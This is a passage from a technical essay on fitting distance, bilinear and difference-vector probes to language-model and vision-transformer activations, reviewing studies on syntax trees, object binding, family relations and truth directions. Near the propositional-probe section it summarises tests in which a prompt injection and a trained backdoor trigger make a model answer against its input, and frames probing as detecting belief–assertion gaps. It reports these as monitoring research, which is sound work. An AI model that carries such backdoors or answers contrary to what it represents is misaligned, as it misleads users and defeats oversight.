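- old = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- cats = (1, 0, 1, 0)
- near = (1, 0, 1, 1)

"Near" and "bark" differ by 1 in three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3, which matches their distance in the tree. The other nine pairs match too. By Pythagoras' theorem, k perpendicular steps of length 1 end at a squared distance of k from the start, so the construction works for any tree. Since the root is at the origin here, the squared length of each word's vector also equals the word's depth.

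An exact fit for n words needs n − 1 perpendicular directions, so a matrix B with 64 rows could in principle fit a sentence of 65 words. This may help explain why accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows in all three models when Hewitt and Manning limited the number of rows in B. It can't be the whole explanation, because all sentences share the same 64 directions.

A drawback of squared distances is that they can violate the triangle inequality, so a detour may be shorter than the direct route. Taking square roots after training restores the inequality and leaves the order of the pairs, and hence the tree, unchanged. A probe can also use a non-Euclidean space. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a "Poincaré probe" that reconstructed trees from BERT better by measuring distances in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance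 from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth.

### Direction and type from the angle

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have trees of the same shape. Each noun is one step from the verb in both trees, so distances cannot show which animal is chasing the other. The depth probe doesn't help either, because both nouns have depth 1.

Squaring x − y discards the direction in which the difference vector points. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, use that direction to recover both the type of a dependency (subject, object, determiner and so on) and which word is the head. Their Polar Probe trains one map B with two losses. One is the distance loss above. The other takes two links with difference vectors s and s′ and penalises

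(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if they don't. This pushes links of one type to point the same way and links of different types to be perpendicular. The angular loss gets ten times the weight of the distance loss.

To classify a new link, the probe compares the link's mapped difference vector with the average vector for each type and picks the type with the largest absolute cosine. The sign of that cosine shows which word is the head, because swapping the two words reverses it.

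Diego-Simón and colleagues tested how well the angle ranks same-type pairs of links above different-type pairs. The Polar Probe's AUROC was 0.95, against 0.74 for the structural probe and 0.50 for a Polar Probe fitted to a language model with random weights. The Polar Probe recovered undirected links about as well as the structural probe. They also used a stricter score that counts a link only if its words, direction and type are all correct. The Polar Probe scored 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B, all at layer 16, and across Llama's layers it scored nearly twice as high as the structural probe. The comparison somewhat favors the Polar Probe, since the structural probe was not trained to separate types.

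Raw activations, with no learned map, scored 0.80 on type, probably because words of the same class lie close together. The cosine between x − y and a fixed average vector is a linear probe on x − y, apart from a division by length. This is enough to recognise a determiner and a noun, but the Polar Probe still depends on distance to tell which determiner belongs to which noun.

### How much of the score comes from the loss

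Hall Maudslay and colleagues saw no reason to give a probe a special loss when parsers already had a standard one. They kept ‖B(x − y)‖² but trained it with the structured perceptron loss, which is the total predicted distance along the true tree minus the total along the minimum spanning tree. For the predictions in the table above, the two trees coincide and the loss is 0. If the predicted cats–bark distance were 1.3, the loss would be 4.3 − 4.1 = 0.2. This parser only has to learn which pairs are near and which are far, whereas the structural probe also has to predict the far distances accurately.

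Hall Maudslay and colleagues fitted both the structural probe and the parser to multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser recovered more links in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English, while the structural probe had the better distance correlation in all nine. Each did better on the measure closer to its own loss. One reviewer objected that building the tree into the loss makes it impossible to ask whether the trees were already in the network. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reply that the structural probe learns from the same trees in the form of distance tables, which seems right to me.

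White and colleagues changed the distance function instead. With their radial-basis kernel and a penalty on large weights, UUAS rose in all six languages tested, from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. But this version had the best distance correlation of the four in only two languages. They conclude that BERT encodes part of its syntax nonlinearly, in a form that resembles its attention mechanism.

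The scores don't support that conclusion, because the kernel leaves the order of the pairs unchanged for a given B, and a minimum spanning tree depends only on that order. If White and colleagues had used the plain squared distance with the same map, they would have got the same trees and the same UUAS. So a linear map that recovers the links better exists, but training with the ordinary loss didn't find it. The kernel gives distant pairs less weight, which has much the same effect as the perceptron loss.

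### Nonsense words

A probe trained on normal sentences can rely on word meanings instead of syntax. For example, it can predict a link between "dogs" and "bark" whatever the sentence's grammar, because the two words are linked in most sentences that contain both. To remove this cue, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced words in a test set with invented ones that had matching grammatical endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and kept the trees the same. They trained the probes on normal text and tested them on both the original and altered sentences.

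The perceptron probe lost an average of 15.4 points of UUAS across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but all three models still beat the baselines, and BERT still led word vectors with position information by 20.4 points. The structural probe did worse. The strongest baseline was a fixed tree for each sentence length, made of the links most common in training. BERT's lead over it in distance correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell below even the baseline that links each word to the next.

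A fixed tree does so well partly because few trees are possible. Five words can form only 125 undirected trees, compared with about a billion when each link also has a direction and one of 36 types.

The drop shows that the probes use meaning, but it does not measure how much syntax the models represent. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that the weakness may lie in the probes. They say a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but there were not enough invented words to do this. The models may also process unfamiliar strings less well than real words.

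### Sentences that defeat the probe

A probe's average score on natural text can hide its bias towards neighbouring words. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural and Polar probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on 80,000 generated sentences that vary one factor at a time.

Accuracy on the subject–verb link fell when adverbs separated the two words, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". At a distance of three words, the drop was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree. In natural text, the probes did no better than raw activations on links whose head was ten steps below the root.

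When a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. It tended to attach the verb to both nouns, as in the earlier example "Old dogs near cats bark". These errors were more common when the two nouns agreed in number, so that either could have been the subject, and when the verb had the wrong ending. BERT-large, whose attention runs in both directions, was somewhat less affected.

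Sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves" separate the effects of syntactic depth and word distance, because the innermost subject and verb are the deepest pair but also adjacent. The probes were most accurate on that pair, so word distance affected accuracy more than depth did.

Word predictability made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the nonsense-word results. One possible explanation is that invented words lack the meaning and familiar grammatical profile that even unlikely real words have.

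Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes, including nonlinear encoding of syntax and errors by the language models themselves. The most practical one is that links in the training text mostly join adjacent words. A probe that learns that adjacent words are linked does well on such text, and the average loss doesn't discourage this.

Despite these failures, the probes far outperformed both raw activations and a word-order baseline on natural text. The map also transfers across languages to some degree. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* reports that one probe recovered tree distances in 11 languages from multilingual BERT.

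### How distances build up across layers

Hewitt and Manning got their best results from middle layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025) examines the order in which parts of the tree appear across layers. It fits a distance probe to a learned weighted average of all layers up to a given one, and measures how much each added layer improves the recovery of particular links. In BERT, links inside subject, object and prepositional phrases form in lower layers, and those between the main verb and its direct dependents form in higher layers. In GPT-2, both kinds form at about the same depth.

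The paper also connects this timing to errors in subject-verb agreement. BERT had to score "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" higher than the same sentence with "avoids". In BERT-base, errors were associated with main-verb links that formed too early, and in BERT-large with links that formed too late. However, the two models made only 16 and 17 errors in 1,000 sentences, so the existence of an ideal timing is still a guess.

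More generally, a model may still produce poor grammar even when a probe can recover accurate syntactic trees from its representations. Agarwal and colleagues, cited in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026), found across 32 models that structural-probe accuracy did not predict how well a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

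### When the tree distance stays fixed

Chen and Chin's own experiment compares questions in which the tree distance between two words is constant:

- What did she see **him eat**?
- What did she expect **him** to **eat**?
- What did she think **he ate**?

The words in bold are one step apart in all three sentences, so a probe that measured only tree distance would give the same value each time. Chen and Chin trained rank-64 probes on every layer of 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and tested them on 1,000 such triples. In most layers of every model, the probes predicted a shorter distance for the "think" version than for the "see" version, and a longer one for the "expect" version. The differences were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3, compared with typical predicted distances of 2 to 3.

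The word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, because the two words are adjacent in both the "see" and the "think" versions. Chen and Chin attribute the pattern to phases, which one branch of linguistics defines as stretches of a sentence that the grammar completes as a unit. On their account, "he" and "ate" are closer because they belong to the same phase.

A simpler explanation is that "he" and "ate" agree in form while "him" and "eat" do not. To rule this out, Chen and Chin kept the sentence unchanged and replaced only the activation at the main verb ("expect") with the one from a matching sentence ("think"), then did the reverse. Phase theory predicts that one swap moves the embedded subject closer to its verb and farther from "what", and that the other does the opposite. The full pattern appeared in 8 of 13 models. The distances depend on more than the annotated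 tree, but the five exceptions, which Chen and Chin cannot explain, leave the phase account unproven. Either way, a change in a distance probe's output need not mean that the relation it was trained on has changed.

### Choosing rank, layer and loss

Sixty-four rows are a reasonable starting point for undirected trees, and the Polar Probe, which also has to separate types, did best with 128 dimensions. These figures come from plentiful data. The English treebank that Diego-Simón and colleagues used has nearly 12,000 training sentences of about 15 words each, with around a hundred pairs per sentence and over a million in total. A relation with only one labelled pair per example needs a much smaller rank. White and colleagues also tried a penalty on the sum of the diagonal entries of BᵀB, which favours low rank, so that the number of directions kept depends partly on the data.

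The middle layers are the place to start. The Polar Probe peaked at layer 16 in BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have 32. It is best to choose the layer on validation sentences and report the score on others. Reporting only the best layer is risky when comparing effects, because they may peak at different layers. For the distance between "what" and the embedded subject, Chen and Chin found no model in which their two contrasts peaked at the same layer, and they instead report the share of layers that show each effect.

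The perceptron loss is the better choice if all that matters is whether two items are linked, and the original loss is better if the size of the distance matters. Neither corrects for training data in which related items are nearly always neighbours, so the training pairs should include related items that are far apart and unrelated items that are side by side.

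## Fitting a bilinear probe: objects, entities and word relations

A distance probe learns from a number for every pair, but many relations have only yes-or-no labels, such as whether two image patches show the same object. A bilinear probe can learn from these labels directly. It computes a score xᵀWy + b for each pair, and the sigmoid function σ turns the score into a probability.

### From labelled pairs to a weight matrix

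Li and colleagues took their training pairs from ADE20K, a set of photographs with labelled object outlines. Each photograph yields 1,369 patches, which form over 900,000 pairs, so in each pass through the data they drew 64 patches per photograph at random and trained on the 2,016 pairs among them. In 72.6% of pairs, the patches belonged to different objects.

The negative pairs determine what the probe has to learn. It can reject a patch of car paired with a patch of sky by comparing their classes, but it can't reject patches from two identical cars that way. If a dataset has few hard negatives like the second pair, the probe will score high while mostly comparing classes.

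Let t be a pair's label, 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". With the standard cross-entropy loss, each step of gradient descent changes W by a small multiple of

(t − σ(xᵀWy + b)) · xyᵀ

where xyᵀ is the table of all products of a feature of x and a feature of y. A positive pair adds its products to W, and a negative pair subtracts them, in proportion to how wrong the probe was. Over many pairs, W comes to favour the products that are typical of related items.

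To limit the rank of W to k, one trains two maps P and Q with k rows each and sets W = PᵀQ. Both should start from small random values. If both start at zero, neither changes during training, because each one's gradient has the other as a factor.

For a symmetric relation, Li and colleagues average the matrix with its transpose, W = ½(PᵀQ + QᵀP). With one row in each map, p and q, this becomes

½(pqᵀ + qpᵀ) = ¼(p + q)(p + q)ᵀ − ¼(p − q)(p − q)ᵀ

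One row of each map therefore gives two features, one with a plus sign and one with a minus. Their probe gets its fixed signs this way because signs are hard to learn directly by gradient descent. A symmetrised probe with k rows can thus have rank 2k. A probe for a directed relation omits the averaging.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, is an alternative to fixing k. Li and colleagues apply it to a full table W and say that it encourages a low effective rank. It shrinks directions that the data don't support, but it doesn't particularly favour a few strong directions over many weak ones. Applying the same penalty to P and Q instead does favour low rank, because it amounts to penalising the sum of W's singular values, which are the strengths of its independent feature pairs.

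The rows of the fitted P and Q are not unique, so they shouldn't be interpreted one by one. Doubling P and halving Q leaves every score unchanged, and so do many ways of mixing the rows. None of these changes affects W, so the analysis should start from its singular value decomposition, which lists the feature pairs in order of strength. The leading singular vectors on each side span the subspace that the probe uses on that side, and for a symmetric W the two subspaces coincide. Li and colleagues call the projection of a patch onto this subspace its binding vector.

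Attention uses the same kind of formula. An attention head maps one activation to a query and another to a key, then takes their dot product, xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y. The rank of the matrix W_QᵀW_K can't exceed the width of the head, which is 56 in the small language models discussed below. So if a bilinear probe of modest rank can read a relation at one layer, a head in the next layer could in principle read it too, though the probe's success doesn't show that any head does.

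### The same-object study

Li and colleagues compared the probe forms on DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained to represent different views of one image consistently. From the middle layers onward, the full quadratic probe (their name for the symmetric bilinear form) beat all the others. The diagonal probe, which multiplies only same-numbered features, beat the linear one, so multiplying features helps. Because the full probe did better still, the information must be spread across features instead of confined to a few dedicated ones.

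The two read-then-compare probes, one for each patch's class and one for its object identity, also did worse than the bilinear probe. The class probe did worse because class can't separate two cars. The identity probe's result is weaker evidence, because that probe was trained on a segmentation task with at most ten object slots per image rather than on pair labels. The bilinear probe also maps each patch separately to a vector and then compares the vectors by a fixed rule. The result therefore favours continuous binding vectors over discrete identities, but it doesn't show that the network represents the relation without first representing which object each patch belongs to.

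They then fitted the full probe to seven models, with the patches aligned so that the baseline was the same for all:

| Model | Training task | Best accuracy (%) | Depth of best layer (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | match views of one image | 86.7 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | match views of one image | 87.5 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | match views of one image | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | match views of one image | 88.8 | 0.77 |
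| Supervised ViT-L | name the main object | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | match images to captions | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | fill in hidden patches | 76.3 | 0.13 |

A probe that always answers "different" scores 72.6%. The probe on DINOv2-Large makes 64% fewer errors than this baseline, and the one on MAE only 14% fewer. A single learned threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings scores 77.16%, above the best result on MAE. Since MAE is also a large vision transformer, Li and colleagues conclude that training, and not architecture alone, produces binding.

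They also tried plain similarity measures and the next layer's own query-key product, training only the constant b, and found that the fitted probe did better. This comparison is hard to judge because, in the formulas as printed, greater similarity lowers the probability that two patches belong together. If the code did the same, these baselines could hardly have done well.

A harder test used an image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. The probe grouped patches by surface appearance in early layers, by individual object in middle layers, and by class in late layers, where it grouped all the cars together. Patches with identical content can have different activations only because of their positions, and a linear probe for position became markedly less accurate at layer 21. The layer where the probe best detects whether two patches belong to the same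 object may therefore be a poor one for telling identical objects apart.

Li and colleagues took an image with four identical cars and subtracted the activations of one car's patches from those of the matching patches in the other three. In a three-dimensional projection, the differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of those three cars. This suggests that the network marks each object by adding roughly the same vector to all of its patches.

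Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the tag. Attention weights correlated only weakly with the probe's scores in the middle layers, at 0.163 and 0.201, which accounts for at most 4% of the variation. They then shuffled the binding vectors among the patches of each image at layer 18 and retrained a simple segmentation layer. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 44.14% to 39.20% for regions of a class, and from 35.14% to 28.19% for individual objects. DINOv2's training loss rose from 0.6182 to 0.6749. When each patch was instead given the average binding vector of its true object, the overlap rose to 37.02% for individual objects but fell slightly, to 43.59%, for regions of a class.

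The larger effect on individual objects is expected if the vectors identify objects. However, the study has no control that shuffles an equally large but unrelated part of the activation, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

The weighted sum failed, so some product of features was clearly needed. It is less clear that this had to be a bilinear form, because nobody fitted a learned distance ‖B(x − y)‖² to the same pairs.

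### Continuity between patches

In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) asked what cues a network uses to bind patches. They trained symmetric bilinear probes on images of two identical blobs, so that colour and shape could not separate the objects. Two controls then broke up the outlines, one by rotating each patch in place and the other by rearranging an object's patches among the positions it occupied.

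Across a range of vision transformers, the probes were usually more accurate on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, but they scored far above the 50.1% baseline on both. Continuous outlines therefore help, while proximity and similarity probably account for much of the remaining accuracy above the baseline. The probes trained only on intact blobs, so unfamiliarity with scrambled ones may also explain part of the gap.

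They then looked for attention heads that track outlines. They moved one edge patch in and out of line with its neighbours and measured how strongly the neighbours attended to it, compared with a rotated copy of the patch. The heads that responded most to alignment were mostly in the first four layers, and largely the same heads responded to open curves and natural objects (average correlation 0.664). Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with their averages often reduced accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, and did so more selectively than removing random heads. The main comparison shows only the layer with the most selective effect for each model, so it overstates the typical effect. Still, the analysis goes beyond decoding by connecting the probe's score to particular parts of the network.

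The study adopted the bilinear probe that performed best for Li and colleagues and tried no others, so it gives no further evidence that the bilinear form is necessary.

### Colour and shape in one summary vector

Some vision transformers also keep a summary vector for the whole image. Huang and colleagues found that a quadratic probe on this vector nearly matched a deep network. Each image in their study used six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, and its 18 objects covered only half of the 36 possible combinations. Knowing that an image contains something red and a circle therefore doesn't settle whether it contains a red circle.

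A probe can rule out red circles by detecting that nothing is red, so accuracy here mixes information about which colours and shapes are present with information about how they are combined. Huang and colleagues separated the two by measuring information in bits. The uncertainty about which objects are present was 39.9 bits, and knowing which colours and shapes are present resolves 7.0 of them.

| Probe on DINOv2-Large | Bits about objects (of 39.9) | Bits beyond colours and shapes (of 32.9) |
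|---|---|---|
| Linear, summary vector | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Quadratic, summary vector | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Four-layer network, summary vector | 19.4 | 13.9 |
| Attention probe, all patches | 36.8 | 31.0 |

The linear probe had removed 37% of the errors, but almost all the information it recovered about objects followed from the list of colours and shapes. It recovered less than 1% of the information about which colour goes with which shape, while the quadratic probe recovered 38%. This is the clearest case in which products were needed, and the closest visual analogue to a single activation that holds both a belief and an assertion but not a comparison of them.

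Huang and colleagues also tested a smaller version, in which the score for "red circle" on a summary vector z is (U_red z)·(V_circle z). All red objects share the map U_red, and all circles share V_circle. This version had a sixth of the weights but lost only 2.4 bits, so a product of a colour reading and a shape reading captures much of the binding information.

Probes still recover less binding information from the summary vector than from the patches. The attention probe, which applies a quadratic probe to a learned weighted average of the patches, removed 96.8% of the errors. Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary vector holds less than half of the binding information. A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information present, so this conclusion depends on the deep network being close to the best possible probe.

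### Family relations and the reversal curse

A language model that learns "A is the parent of B" often fails to infer "B is the child of A", a failure known as the reversal curse. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* examines it in 27 small transformers trained from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families. The training data omitted every "father" and "mother" fact for half of the families, although the remaining facts implied them. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. With strong enough weight decay, some also inferred nearly all the missing ones.

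The paper then compares three ways in which a model might represent a relation between a subject's activation s and an object's activation o:

- **Linear map:** o ≈ Ws + c, where W and c belong to the relation.
- **Translation:** o ≈ s + r, with one fixed offset r per relation.
- **Bilinear form:** sᵀMo is close to 1 for true pairs and 0 for false ones.

The linear map does not come from fitting pairs. It comes from the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the model's final-layer output changes when each number in the subject's activation changes, averaged over ten facts. The translation is the average of o − s. Only the bilinear probe learns from both true and false pairs. It arranges the activations of 1,250 people as the rows of a table A, puts the true pairs into a table X of ones and zeros, and minimises

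½‖X − AMAᵀ‖² + (λ/2)‖M‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. This is ridge regression, so it has an exact solution and needs no gradient descent.

Of the 1.56 million pairs in X, only 375 are true for "husband", and nearly all the false pairs are of people from different families. A probe could classify most pairs correctly by checking whether the family names match. The paper therefore uses a baseline of one third. Each family has three husbands, and a probe that ignores the subject would have to pick one at random.

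On new families, the bilinear probe exceeded 95% in layers 6 to 9 of the models that had escaped the curse. The linear map and the translation stayed near or below one third, except that the translation succeeded on "husband" and "wife". In the models that had not escaped, all three probes did poorly on average, although the linear map was accurate for some relations in a few of these models.

The bilinear score sᵀMo is the dot product of o with Mᵀs, a linear map of s, so the probe's success means that some linear map does point to the right person. The comparison therefore doesn't show that linear maps are inadequate. The Jacobian did not find that map, even with 500 facts instead of ten, but it was instead estimating how the subject's activation affects the model's output. A fairer test would train all three forms on the same true and false pairs.

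The paper also tests whether the fitted matrices behave like relations, and finds that transposing the matrix for "husband" gives one that works for "wife". The fitting procedure guarantees this, so the result provides no evidence beyond the probe's original accuracy. If B is the husband of A, then A is the wife of B, so the table X for one relation is the transpose of the table for the other. With the same λ, the best M for one is then the transpose of the best M for the other.

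The composition test is more informative. Multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" gave a matrix that identified fathers, most accurately in the same middle layers. The fitting procedure does not guarantee this result, so it is evidence about how the activations are arranged.

When the researchers edited models to give someone a new husband, those with accurate bilinear probes also tended to update the related facts about the wife and children (R² = 0.939 across models). Weight decay could have caused both the bilinear structure and the consistent updates. The models were small and trained on clean synthetic text, and the researchers leave open whether large pretrained models store facts this way.

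### Word relations

Cao and colleagues tried bilinear probes on pretrained models and ordinary text and got much weaker results. They gave each of six relations between nouns its own matrix: category and member in both directions, whole and part in both directions, synonyms, and opposites. A seventh matrix covered unrelated pairs, and the probe chose the class with the highest score.

They tested the probe only on words that had not appeared in training in any form, and they never took both words of a pair from the same sentence, where co-occurrence could reveal the answer. They also trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its score, to remove what the probe could learn from the frequency of each relation alone.

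After that correction, the highest F1 score for any real relation was 0.27, for whole and part in Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Synonyms never scored above 0.12. The best score for opposites was 0.16, from fastText, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context. Unrelated pairs reached 0.46, so the probes were better at detecting that two words were unrelated than at identifying how two words were related.

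Cao and colleagues also swapped the two words in each pair. A probe that classifies "bird" as the category of "robin" should also classify "robin" as a member of the category "bird". The share of pairs classified correctly in both orders was at most 0.18 above the random-vector control.

Constraining the matrices would guarantee that the probe's answers stay consistent when the two words are swapped. The matrices for synonyms, opposites and unrelated pairs would be symmetric, and the two matrices for each directed relation would be transposes of each other. This would reduce the number of weights and probably help a detector, but it would defeat the purpose of the test, which was to find out whether the activations themselves have these properties. Someone fitting a bilinear probe should therefore impose symmetry only when it is known to hold for the relation, not when it is the hypothesis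 being tested.

The low scores may be partly due to the probe. Cao and colleagues used full-rank matrices and did not try a lower rank, even though the whole-part pairs in the data came from only 353 pairs of word senses. They argue that joining or subtracting the two vectors is a weaker way to represent relations. The algebra supports this, but they fitted neither alternative, so they did not test whether these relations need a bilinear form.

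### Binding subspaces and propositional probes

A statement such as "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist" creates a relation that holds only in that text, unlike word relations, which belong to the vocabulary. The model has to keep track of who has which job. In an earlier study, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models do this with a kind of tag, a low-dimensional vector added to the activations of both the person and the attribute. They could make a model swap two people's attributes by editing the tags.

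In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt turned this into a method for reading whole propositions. Linear probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens. For each attribute, a bilinear score then identifies the name whose tag matches best. The output is a list of propositions, such as "Greg works as a nurse".

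The matrix for this score comes from the model's behaviour, without fitting to labels, so the score can't be a result of the probe memorising training pairs. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt start from activations with the tags averaged out, so that the model has no basis for matching people with attributes. They add a small vector to a name's activation and another to an attribute's, and measure how the two changes together affect the model's tendency to link them. The second derivative of this effect is a matrix with one entry for each pair of features, like W. Its leading singular vectors span the binding subspace, where "Greg" lies close to "nurse" but not to "physicist".

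The probes were developed on simple English templates, but they also worked on short stories and on Spanish translations. The tests most relevant to lying involved three situations in which the model's answers departed from the text it had been given:

- a prompt injection, where wording in the input steers the model towards a wrong answer
- a backdoor, where fine-tuning has taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger appears
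- gender bias, where stereotypes influence the model's answer about who has which job

In all three cases, the propositions that the probes read from the activations were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. The backdoor is probably the most demanding test, because fine-tuning could have changed how the model represents the text as well as how it answers. A prompt injection that comes after the text is a less demanding test. Activations in these models can't depend on later tokens, so the injection could not have changed what the probes read.

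These results show that a model can represent its input accurately and still give a wrong answer about it. That is close to a mismatch between belief and assertion, but the propositions concern what a short text says, and the model may not represent whether the text is true. The bilinear score only identifies who has which attribute, so detecting the wrong answer still requires comparing the resulting proposition with the output.

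### Reading an index instead of scoring a pair

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) read similar information without scoring pairs. Suppose a text says where a table was manufactured and designed, then where a brush was manufactured and designed. If the brush was designed in France, "France" belongs to the second entity and the second relation. Dai and colleagues trained a linear method, partial least squares regression, to predict these two numbers (here 2 and 2) from the activation at "France" alone.

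In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, two to five dimensions from the middle layers were enough for near-perfect fits. Plotted in the two leading dimensions, the attributes formed a grid with the entity's number along one axis and the relation's number along the other. Dai and colleagues call each position in the grid a cell.

They then moved an attribute's activation across the grid and measured how strongly the model favoured that attribute as the answer to a question. The preference peaked in the attribute's original cell and fell smoothly with distance from that cell's centre. Disturbing the activations along the grid's dimensions sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while disturbing them along random dimensions had little or no effect. The same-object ablation lacked this random-dimension control, so this result is stronger evidence that the model uses what the probe reads.

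The cell-based method needs a number for every entity and relation. Numbering them is easy in generated text that introduces them in a fixed order, but harder in a conversation that returns to the same people many times. The method can, however, distinguish several relations of the same entity, such as where something was made and where it was designed. The binding subspace can score any name against any attribute without numbering, but its basic score shows only that the two belong together, so the relation has to be inferred from the type of attribute.

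For short texts like these, a bilinear form is convenient but not necessary, because read-then-compare should also work wherever researchers can label the index.

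## Fitting a probe on difference vectors

A linear probe on the difference between two activations takes far less compute to fit than a bilinear probe. Researchers use difference vectors in two ways. Some subtract paired activations only during training, to find a single direction that they then apply to one activation at a time. Others give the probe the difference as input, so they need two activations every time they use it. Only the second method gives a relational probe, and evidence that one method works is not evidence that the other does.

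### Differences used only in training

A contrast pair is two texts that match except in the property of interest. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) builds such pairs by answering each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true and the other false, but the paper's method, Contrast-Consistent Search, does not use truth labels.

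The final word is the most obvious difference within a pair, so they remove its effect first. From every "Yes" activation they subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations, then divide by the standard deviation, and they do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe whose output p is a probability, with the loss

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the normalised activations for "Yes" and "No". The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 for everything. The result is a direction in activation space, although nothing in the loss determines which end of it means "true". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) suggests that the contrast pairs do much of the work here and that the consistency loss may matter little.

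In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) explicitly subtract one activation from the other in each pair, typically using 5 to 128 pairs. They normalise these differences and find their first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most, then use labels to choose its sign. To score a new text, they take the dot product of this direction with the text's normalised activation, so they need no second activation.

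Principal component analysis usually begins by subtracting the mean. If every difference is calculated as true minus false, the mean is the truth direction, and this step removes it. Randomizing the order within pairs avoids this problem, as does averaging the differences in a fixed order instead of using principal component analysis. This average equals the mean true activation minus the mean false activation, so pairing affects it only by balancing the content of the two groups.

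Training on differences also gives no cut-off for classifying single activations, because subtraction cancels any constant in the score. Subtraction cancels the effect of topic too, but topic still affects the score when the probe is applied to one activation at a time. A direction can therefore rank the two members of every pair correctly and still score true statements about one topic below false statements about another.

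The members of a pair may also differ in features other than truth. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the most prominent feature left after the usual normalisation may not be the model's knowledge. The paper adds a clustering step to the normalisation to remove other prominent features as well.

Pairing can help even without subtraction. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated 500 multi-step arithmetic problems and made corrupted copies in which an earlier answer was wrong. The clean and corrupted contexts share the same question and next prompt, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting hard problems. A linear probe on single activations separated corrupted from clean contexts with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. When the same probe had to predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong,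 its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53. The probe learned only the contrast in its training pairs, which was between corrupted and clean contexts rather than between wrong and right final answers.

The pairs still differ in the wrong value, including its digits, units and length. A probe trained on four kinds of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, whichever kind was held out, so it did not depend on the surface features of one kind. However, when Goel and colleagues probed the last token, most of the signal appeared after a single layer, where the AUROC rose from 0.5 to about 0.9. One layer seems unlikely to be enough to check the arithmetic, so some of the signal may come from simpler cues.

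### What subtraction removes and what it loses

Suppose activations have three coordinates: the topic, the position in the conversation, and a truth value. The activation x is taken at the end of the question, and its third coordinate is the model's belief about a proposition. The activation y is taken at the end of the answer, and its third coordinate is the model's assertion.

| Belief | Assertion | x | y | x − y |
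|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | affirms | (7, 2, 1) | (7, 5, 1) | (0, −3, 0) |
| false | denies | (4, 2, −1) | (4, 5, −1) | (0, −3, 0) |
| true | denies | (7, 2, 1) | (7, 5, −1) | (0, −3, 2) |
| false | affirms | (4, 2, −1) | (4, 5, 1) | (0, −3, −2) |

Subtraction removes the topic because x and y share it. The difference in position is −3 in every row, so a constant in the probe can cancel it. The third coordinate keeps only the gap between belief and assertion, so an honest "yes" and an honest "no" become identical. With graded values, a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 looks the same as a drop from 0.3 to 0.1. A probe on x − y can therefore show that two values differ, but in general it can't recover either value.

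The example assumes that both vectors encode truth along the same direction. If x encoded belief in one coordinate and y encoded assertion in another, the difference vector would contain both, and the probe would have to solve the exclusive-or problem within a single vector.

Subtraction can also add noise. Suppose only y carries the signal, and the irrelevant variation along the probe's direction has variance σ² in each vector and correlation ρ between them. The irrelevant variation in the difference then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.9 it is a fifth of σ², but at ρ = 0.2 it is 1.6 times σ². Subtracting x is worthwhile only if the two contexts are closely matched.

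### The change in activation after reading new text
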